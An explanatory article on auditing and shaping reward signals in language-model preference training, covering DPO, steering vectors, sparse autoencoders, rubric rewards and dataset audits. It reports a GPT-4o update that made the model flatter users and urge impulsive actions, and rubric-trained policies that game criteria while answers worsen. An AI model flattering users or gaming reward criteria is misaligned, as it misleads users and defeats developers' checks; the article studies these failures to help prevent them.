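# Auditing and shaping the reward signal in preference training of language models

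## Preference training and the tools for reading a model's concepts

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, in which developers teach the model from comparisons between responses. Before this stage, developers train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that preference training is useful because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one, and because there is no correct answer to imitate for a poem or a tone of voice.

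But a model can learn more from comparisons than their makers intend. If the better responses in a dataset also tend to use more bold text, a model trained on that dataset can learn to use more bold text as well as to write better responses. Auditing the reward signal means finding out which properties of responses a set of comparisons favours. Shaping it means changing the data or the training so that the model learns a given property less, or more. A *concept* is a property that a person can name, such as bold text or refusing a request.

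### One pair, from label to probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser". For example, the prompt might be "Why does ice float?" One response explains in a plain sentence that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. The other gives the same correct explanation under a heading, with key words in bold, bullet points and a snowflake emoji. If a person or a program marks the formatted response as better, it becomes $y_w$ and the plain one becomes $y_l$.

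That record contains very little of the annotator's judgment. Annotators often grade the difference between two answers on a scale, which had eight points in the early work on Anthropic's Claude, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The training data then doesn't show whether an annotator found the formatted answer slightly nicer or far better.

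Often no person compares the two responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolci, the open datasets that the Allen Institute for AI used to tune its Olmo 3 models after pretraining. The preference set holds 259,922 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of these are "delta-learning" pairs, in which Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, wrote the chosen response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so the label depends on the model's size. If the larger model also uses more headings, the formatted answer about ice is preferred for a reason unrelated to what it says about ice. For another 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged a pool of responses, and the worst became the rejected one. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

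Ettinger and colleagues wanted a wide gap in quality because an earlier version, in which nearly all the writers were strong models, had brought no improvement. They also saw that both methods favour long answers, so they filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differ in length by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A label on its own gives a network nothing to adjust. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison:

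$$P(\text{chosen response wins}) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for response $y$ to prompt $x$; $r_w$ is the reward of the chosen response and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. If the two answers about ice have equal rewards, the formatted one wins with probability 0.5. The probability rises to 0.73 if its reward is one point higher, and to 0.95 if it is three points higher. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. An auditor can therefore interpret a reward of 4 only by comparing it with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

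### From rewards to a policy

The older way to use this formula is to build a reward model. Developers take the SFT model, add a layer on top that outputs one number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, averaged over all the pairs. For the ice pair, this loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.05 when the formatted answer's reward is three points higher. The network may base that higher reward on the bold text, the emoji or something else, since the label doesn't specify which concept to reward.

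Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

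$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start to produce text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

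This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the two answers about ice are equally likely under the reference model and the formatted one earns one point more. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the formatted answer 2.7 times as often as the plain one. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it does so about 55 times as often, so a small difference in reward can make one answer nearly certain.

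Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both members of a pair and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains contains no separate reward model, and it is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

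$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ the average over it. The logarithm $g(y)$ compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's, and the loss computes it for both the chosen and the rejected response. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term; it enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. DPO trains only on the fixed pairs, without sampling from the policy. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO.

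Before the first training step, the policy equals the reference model, so for the ice pair both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used interpretability tools to audit Dolci and to change what models learn from it. They set $\beta$ to 2 in one group of runs. With that value, if training raises the log-probability of the formatted answer by 0.4 and lowers that of the plain one by 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 1, the predicted preference rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The pair also has less effect on the update, because DPO scales each pair's gradient by how wrongly the policy still orders it, and this factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this scaling can cause the model to degenerate.

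The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each training step therefore raises the probability of the heading, the asterisks around the bold words and the snowflake, along with the explanation of density.

Anyone with both the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can compute the reward implicit in DPO training. For any response, this reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt, so an auditor can test a DPO policy much as they would a reward model. The standard recipe samples both responses from the reference model, but in data such as Dolci, the delta-learning pairs come from Qwen models. The loss then adjusts the probability of texts that the policy might rarely produce, so an auditor has to use samples from the policy itself to measure how its outputs changed.

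### Four instruments

All four tools start from a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model used in many of the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, each list has 4,096 numbers. One can treat such a list as a point in space. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in that space, so that activations lie further along the direction when the concept is present.

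The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Collect many responses with heavy formatting and many plain ones to the same prompts, run them all through the model, and average the activations at one layer for each group. With $\bar h^{+}$ for the formatted average and $\bar h^{-}$ for the plain one, the *difference-of-means direction* is

$$w = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

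The method takes two sets of responses and produces one unit-length direction, $w$. What the sets share, such as the physics of ice, cancels out. Any other consistent difference between them remains, so if the formatted answers are also longer, $w$ will partly represent response length. The method detects the concept in a new response by taking the dot product of each token's activation with $w$ and keeping the highest value.

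Bhalla and colleagues built such directions at layer 16 for six *traits*, concepts that describe the general manner of a model's answers. The traits included cheerfulness and "goblin weave", the habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations. On 200 held-out prompts, the directions separated responses with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the examples that defined the directions and the test responses, using the same template, so responses from real users' conversations could well be harder to classify.

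A direction becomes a *steering vector* when someone adds it to the activations while the model runs: $h \leftarrow h + m\,v$, where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ the direction and $m$ the strength. This changes the probabilities for the next token. Steering can produce or suppress a concept, but it doesn't detect whether the concept is present. With a formatting direction and a positive $m$, the model should answer the question about ice with more headings and bold text; a negative $m$ should push it towards the plain sentence.

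A direction that detects a trait well can still steer it poorly, even though the same difference of means can serve both purposes. Among the six traits, the directions for overconfidence and for conflict avoidance (declining to take sides on contested questions) both detected their trait with an F1 of 0.97. Bhalla and colleagues then steered with each at its best strength and had a language model grade the trait in the output from 0 to 2. Overconfidence averaged 1.60, but conflict avoidance reached only 0.18, which is hardly any effect. Anyone who plans to use a direction in training should test it in the role it will have there.

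A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations $h$. Training requires labeled examples, such as several thousand responses marked as containing bold text or not. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 for responses with bold text and close to 0 for those without it. An attention probe also learns which tokens of a response to weigh most. The output is a probability, used for detection. One can also try to steer the model by adding a linear probe's weights to its activations, and Bhalla and colleagues count probes among the candidate steering methods. But a probe is trained only to separate the two groups, so its effect on the model's output again has to be tested.

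Both methods require somebody to name the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a network with two halves. The first takes one activation and turns it into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $f_i(h)$ is the strength of one *feature*, each $d_i$ is that feature's direction, and $b$ is a constant. The SAE is trained on ordinary text without labels to reconstruct $h$ accurately. On the formatted answer about ice, one feature might respond to the asterisks that open bold text, another to emoji and a third to mentions of density. After training, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and proposes a description, which may be wrong. Some SAEs take embeddings instead of activations. An embedding represents a whole text as one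 list of numbers.

An SAE can both detect a concept, through the value of $f_i$, and steer the model, by adding $d_i$ to the activations, though a single concept may be spread over several features. Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which at most 128 can be active at a time. It reproduces 83 percent of the variance in activations on Dolci's preference pairs, and an audit that relies on the SAE alone would miss whatever lies in the other 17 percent. Their main text places the SAE at layer 24 and their appendix at layer 20, and the two also give different training texts, so anyone repeating the audit would first have to settle which is right.

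Bhalla and colleagues treat the projection on a direction, the raw output of a probe and the activation of an SAE feature all as estimates of the log-odds that a response expresses a concept. Only the probe is trained to output log-odds. The other two have their own scales, and the best cut-offs for the six trait directions ranged from 2.45 for cheerfulness to 4.79 for overconfidence. A score of 3 would therefore indicate that cheerfulness is present but that overconfidence is absent, and a strength that suits one trait may be too much for another.

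Changing what a model learns can also make it worse at other tasks, so these experiments need a measure of general ability, usually OLMES. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an open standard that fixes the prompts, examples and scoring for ten multiple-choice tests. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues had found that published results for Llama2-13B on a single science test ranged from 48.8 to 67.6 depending on the set-up. Bhalla and colleagues use the later evaluation suite of the same name, which they describe as focused on logical reasoning and mathematics. A steady OLMES score is therefore weak evidence about tone or conversation, and for their trait experiments they added AlpacaEval, a set of more conversational prompts.

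## Why one reward number does not determine what a model learns

Preference training gives each response a single reward number. A correct, heavily formatted answer that scores three points might have earned them for its explanation, its headings, or some of each. In every case, the best policy raises the odds of that answer relative to one that scores nothing by the same factor. What earned the points makes a difference for other answers, which may have a good explanation without headings, or headings without a good explanation.

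### From reward to probabilities

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this exact, and its derivation takes only a few steps. For one prompt $x$, with $\pi_0$ as the reference model, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the bracket becomes

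$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator need not add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a proper distribution; call that $\pi^*$. The whole objective is then

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

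Bhalla and colleagues describe this as an exponential tilt of the base distribution. Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a prompt contain bold text, and bold text adds one point to the reward while nothing else affects it. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of bold text increase from 1:1 to 2.72:1, so its share rises from 50 to 73 percent. A point for a correct explanation would have raised the odds of a correct explanation by the same factor.

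Developers usually want several things at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a compressed product of classifiers, one for each concept. If $c_i(x,y)$ is the score that a classifier for concept $i$ gives to a response, the reward is $\sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$ and the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}\,\Big[\prod_i c_i(x,y)\Big]^{1/\beta}$$

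or, in logarithms,

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. If the classifier for bold text gives the formatted answer 0.90 and the plain one 0.33, their log scores differ by 1.0, which is the one point of the example. Some terms in the sum stand for concepts that developers meant to reward. Others are there only because a concept happens to accompany the preferred label. Removing an unwanted concept means subtracting its term, or arranging for something else during training to account for it, which Bhalla and colleagues call "explaining away".

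The sum is a modelling choice. One can write any reward in this form, if necessary with a single "concept" whose score is $\exp(r)$, and can usually divide the same reward into concepts in many ways. The formula becomes useful only if one also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption.

The value of a concept can depend on the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), which treats preference learning as a problem of cause and effect, gives conciseness as an example. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so no fixed weight on conciseness suits both. The sum can accommodate this because each classifier also takes the prompt as an input, so "as concise as this task requires" can be a concept. But that concept is harder to measure than the number of words,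 and probably harder to capture with a single direction in a model's activations.

Concepts also occur together in the model's own answers. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers are accurate and half contain bold text, but that bold text appears in 80 percent of the accurate answers and only 20 percent of the wrong ones. If the reward adds one point for accuracy and nothing for bold text, with $\beta = 1$, training raises the share of accurate answers from 50 to 73 percent and the share with bold text from 50 to 64 percent. An auditor who saw only the increase in bold text would wrongly conclude that the reward contained a term for it. Bhalla and colleagues concede that their flat sum does not hold for related concepts, and in their experiments an intervention on one formatting habit often changed the others.

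### Three rewards that fit the same labels

Even if concepts were independent, labels would not be enough to recover the reward. Let the reward be a weighted sum of two measurements, $r = w_a a + w_b b$, where $a$ is an answer's accuracy and $b$ is how much bold text it uses. Suppose that in every training pair, the chosen answer scores one unit higher than the rejected one on both measurements. The difference in reward is then always $w_a + w_b$, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probabilities for any weights with the same sum.

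| Weight on accuracy | Weight on boldness | Probability that the chosen answer wins in training | Probability that a plain accurate answer beats a bold wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three reward models have the same training loss, about 0.13 per pair, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not change that. But when an accurate answer without bold is paired with a wrong answer in bold, one model nearly always favors the accurate answer, another favors neither, and the third nearly always favors the wrong answer.

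Which of them training produces depends on the network. If both weights start at zero and the network trains by gradient descent, every pair raises the two weights by the same amount, so the result is (1, 1) when their sum reaches 2. But the network might represent boldness on a scale three times as large as accuracy, which is plausible for something as easy to detect as pairs of asterisks. The gradient on the boldness weight is then three times as large, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect, so boldness gains influence nine times as fast. When the total reaches 2, the effective weights are 0.2 for accuracy and 1.8 for boldness, and the plain accurate answer wins with probability 0.17. Bhalla and colleagues make the general point that when a reward is underspecified, the data and the policy's inductive biases (the solutions that a network finds most easily) determine which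 behaviours training rewards.

The fault lies mostly in the data, not in the use of a single number. If the data included enough pairs in which a plain accurate answer beats a bold wrong one, only a reward that puts more weight on accuracy would fit, and that reward would still be a scalar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which labels reveal differences in reward. The label has to reflect the preference the person would have for those texts. No hidden factor may influence both which texts people see and how they judge them. The concepts have to include everything that affects the reward. Every combination of those concepts must also have some chance of appearing, which is known as positivity or overlap. The table's training pairs violate overlap completely, so no method of fitting can separate the two effects.

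Real concepts are seldom perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much harm a partial correlation does, using UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that rates each response's truthfulness and instruction following from 0 to 5. They defined a reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, used it to label pairs, and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on the texts and labels alone. When new pairs had the same correlation between the two qualities as the training pairs, accuracy was 69.3 percent at a correlation of zero and 67.6 percent at 0.9. When the new pairs had a negative correlation instead, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent as the training correlation rose from zero to 0.9. Guessing would give 50 percent.

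Across UltraFeedback, the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63. At a correlation of 0.6, the models scored 67.8 percent on familiar pairs and 59.7 percent on the others, so a developer who tests only on held-out pairs from the same source would miss most of the problem. The labels came from a known rule, which makes this a clean test, but the size of the drop may well differ with human judgments.

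Splitting the reward into separate numbers helps only if the training data vary enough to train each one. In the same work, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which one set of conversations is judged for helpfulness and another, with different kinds of prompts, is judged for harmlessness. A version with synthetic labels has both judgments for both sets. They compared models that have a separate reward output for each objective with a simpler model that takes the objective as an extra input. When training paired each objective only with its own kind of prompt, as the original dataset does, every model scored just below 55 percent on the other kind. When some of the training data paired objectives with the other kind of prompt, the models with separate outputs did clearly better.

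But a single number still makes the fault harder to find. A reward model with weights (0, 2) has the same training accuracy as one with weights (2, 0), and nobody can tell the two apart by their rewards on such pairs. The usual chosen-or-rejected label doesn't record the annotator's reason for each choice, which could have resolved the ambiguity without new pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting these reasons.

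### Two cases at OpenAI

Adding several rewards together creates another problem, even if each of them is sensible. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, covering for example correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

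The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that being supportive, part of the personality the company had aimed for, is desirable but can have unintended side effects.

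Changing the weights on two rewards can change whether training encourages flattery. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer and the feedback reward adds two. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, flattery lowers the answer's combined reward by 0.4 points. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so training makes flattery more likely instead of less, even though neither reward has changed.

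No formal test caught the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. Two days of early usage and complaints made the problem clear, and by Monday 28 April OpenAI had begun to restore the previous version. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to please people who press those buttons would do well on it.

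The evidence against the feedback reward is circumstantial. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and describes no training run with only the feedback reward removed. The feedback reward is still a plausible cause, especially because the people who give the feedback also write the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a person's aims can then affect both the prompt and the rating.

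The "goblin weave" trait in the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues has a real counterpart, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to one reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI staff looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

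This suggested that the training for that personality was responsible, but it did not yet identify a particular reward. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

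Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences between tasks as an explanation, so this is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o. It does not show whether the word itself raised the score. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI designed the reward to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblin with something duller and scoring the same answer again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test, or how large the differences in score were.

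The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs under that prompt, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The exponential formula does not predict this, because it gives each prompt its own optimum, and rewarding answers to one prompt does not change the best policy for any other. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change learned for one can carry over to the others.

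Later training stages probably reinforced the habit. Developers use some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to that model's Codex prompt.

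### Rubrics

A natural response to all this is to write down what the reward is for. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model acting as judge checks the answer against each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on the resulting score:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A person can see which criteria an answer met, which ordinary reward models don't show, but the policy still receives one number.

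Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers, and used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. Of the scoring methods they tried, giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating worked best. Compared with a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the larger gain may reflect how that model tends to score answers.

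The reference answers also accounted for much of the improvement. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the policy scored 23.9 percent after training on plain ratings and 31.7 percent when the judge could see a reference answer but had no rubric. It scored 32.0 percent with rubrics written without reference answers and 35.9 percent with rubrics written with them.

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues. One question from Gunjal and colleagues asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Naming ethanol, the right answer, is one of seven criteria in its rubric and one of two "essential" ones with weight 1.0. The rest are three "important" criteria at 0.7, an "optional" one at 0.3 and a "pitfall" to avoid at 0.9. An answer that named benzene but met all the other criteria would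 receive 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81 percent of the maximum reward. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

Grouping does not help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy trained on rubrics with the model it started from, using strong language models as judges. The judges favoured the trained policy when they were given the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model when they were not. Training can raise the score on the listed criteria while factual precision, relevance and conciseness get worse, if the rubric doesn't mention them. Checking the criteria more accurately reduced the judges' preference for the original model but did not eliminate it. *Rubric Dropout*, described in *RubricArmor* (2026), leaves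 out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* itself repairs defects in the rubric before training. Neither method guarantees that anyone will notice a missing criterion.

A fixed list of general criteria, including concision and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for individual questions. Criteria for things to avoid, called pitfall criteria, are especially hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all of them, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that writing effective ones requires anticipating how the model will fail. For example, few people writing a rubric for a playful personality would have thought to include a limit on goblins.

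Criteria can also come from the preference data, so people have to anticipate less. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a language model the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt and asks it for criteria that distinguish them. The model then judges the pair again using this rubric, which is kept only if the judgment matches the original label. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this material averaged 70.1 across several benchmarks, against 61.7 for the best baseline of similar size. In case studies, the rubrics reduced mistaken preferences for overlong answers.

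But the three reward models in the table all agree with the labels. If the chosen answers in a dataset are always more accurate and always use more bold text, the criterion "uses more bold text" passes the filter as easily as "is more accurate". Bhalla and colleagues raise a similar concern that additive rubrics can reward concepts that merely correlate with the intended ones. To catch such a criterion, an auditor needs a list of everything that separates chosen from rejected responses across the dataset, including properties that nobody intended to reward.

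## How to list what a preference dataset rewards

A list of what a preference dataset rewards has to include properties that nobody thought of, so it can't be written from memory. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) presents a method that compiles the list from the dataset's response pairs. The method returns up to 32 short descriptions, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting" (Markdown is the markup behind the headings, bullet points and bold text in chatbot answers), and estimates how much each property changes a response's chance of being preferred.

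A preference pair comes about in three stages. Somebody supplies a prompt $x$, one or more models write the responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and somebody adds a label $\ell$, which is 1 if $y_A$ wins and 0 if $y_B$ does. The probability of the whole record is

$$\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot\Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

*Measurable preferences* are the properties on which the two responses in a pair differ. They depend only on the prompts and responses, so an auditor can list them before anyone labels the pairs. *Expressed preferences* are the differences that predict the label. In the pair about ice, formatting is measurable but accuracy is not, because both answers give the same correct explanation. If every pair in a dataset were like that one, an auditor could learn from the labels whether annotators like bold text, but not whether they care about accuracy.

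### From pairs to descriptions

The auditor first shuffles which response is $A$ and which is $B$. Many datasets store the chosen response first, so without the shuffle every label would be 1.

An embedding model then turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and we take the difference $e_\Delta = e(y_A) - e(y_B)$. An SAE rewrites this difference as 32 feature values, $z_1$ to $z_{32}$, of which about four are nonzero on average. During training, BatchTopK keeps the strongest $4B$ values across a batch of $B$ pairs and sets the rest to zero. The number of active features can therefore vary by pair, from perhaps one for two nearly identical answers to seven for two very different ones. After training, a learned threshold replaces this batch-wide selection.

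Each feature $z_j$ can be positive or negative. If $z_j$ represents formatting, a positive value means that $A$ has more of it, and a negative value means that $B$ does. Ordinary SAEs don't allow negative values, and Movva and colleagues found that such an SAE wastes features by learning each concept twice, once for $A$ and once for $B$.

This SAE has only 32 features, compared with about 65,000 in the one that Bhalla and colleagues trained on activations. But it only has to describe how two answers to the same prompt differ, not text in general, and each dataset gets its own SAE. Using 128 features did not improve predictions of the label, and more of the features repeated one another. On one dataset, though, the larger SAE produced 72 distinct features with reliable descriptions, compared with 24 for the smaller one, so an auditor looking for oddities may well prefer the longer list.

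Each feature is a column of numbers, so the auditor needs a description of what it measures. GPT-5 reads five pairs from the top 5 percent of the feature's values and proposes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then tests each proposed description on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active, marking +1 if the description fits $A$ better, −1 if it fits $B$ better and 0 if it fits neither. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. The auditor keeps the description with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

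This test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and fidelity averaged 0.33 over the seven datasets in the study. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. The SAE is still worth using, since only 4.9 of 32 passed when the features came from principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data in fewer dimensions. But a description with a correlation of 0.33 is only a rough guide to its feature, and Movva and colleagues advise reading pairs with high, middling and low values of the feature before relying on the description.

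### How to read a coefficient

Labels come in only at the last step. For each feature that passed, a logistic regression estimates

$$\Pr(\ell = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta n)$$

where $\Delta n$ is the difference in word count, $\alpha$ is a constant, and both $z_j$ and $\Delta n$ are in units of their standard deviation. The length term is there because annotators often favour long answers. Without it, any property that is common in long answers would get credit for their length.

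Suppose $\beta_j$ is 0.5. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature then multiplies the odds that $A$ wins by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65 (the paper's "log-odds" here is a slip). This raises a 50 percent chance of winning (odds of 1:1) to 62 percent (1.65:1), but a 90 percent chance only to 94 percent.

Standard deviations are hard to picture for a feature that is zero in most pairs, so Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. This is $A$'s predicted chance of winning when $A$ has more of the property, minus its chance when $B$ has more, with the difference in length held fixed. Because the order of the responses is random, the two chances add up to about 100 percent. A change of +19 points therefore means the response with more of the property wins about 59.5 percent of the time, not 69 percent.

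The two measures can differ greatly for the same feature. In one dataset, writing in prose instead of lists has a coefficient of −0.37, which would lower a 50 percent chance of winning to 41 percent. Its change in win rate is −48 points, so the prose answer wins only about 26 percent of the time. The feature is active in just 16 percent of pairs, and its value in those pairs is far more than one standard deviation from zero. Ranking by coefficient favours common properties, so an auditor who worries about rare but strong ones should also sort by change in win rate.

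### What seven datasets reward

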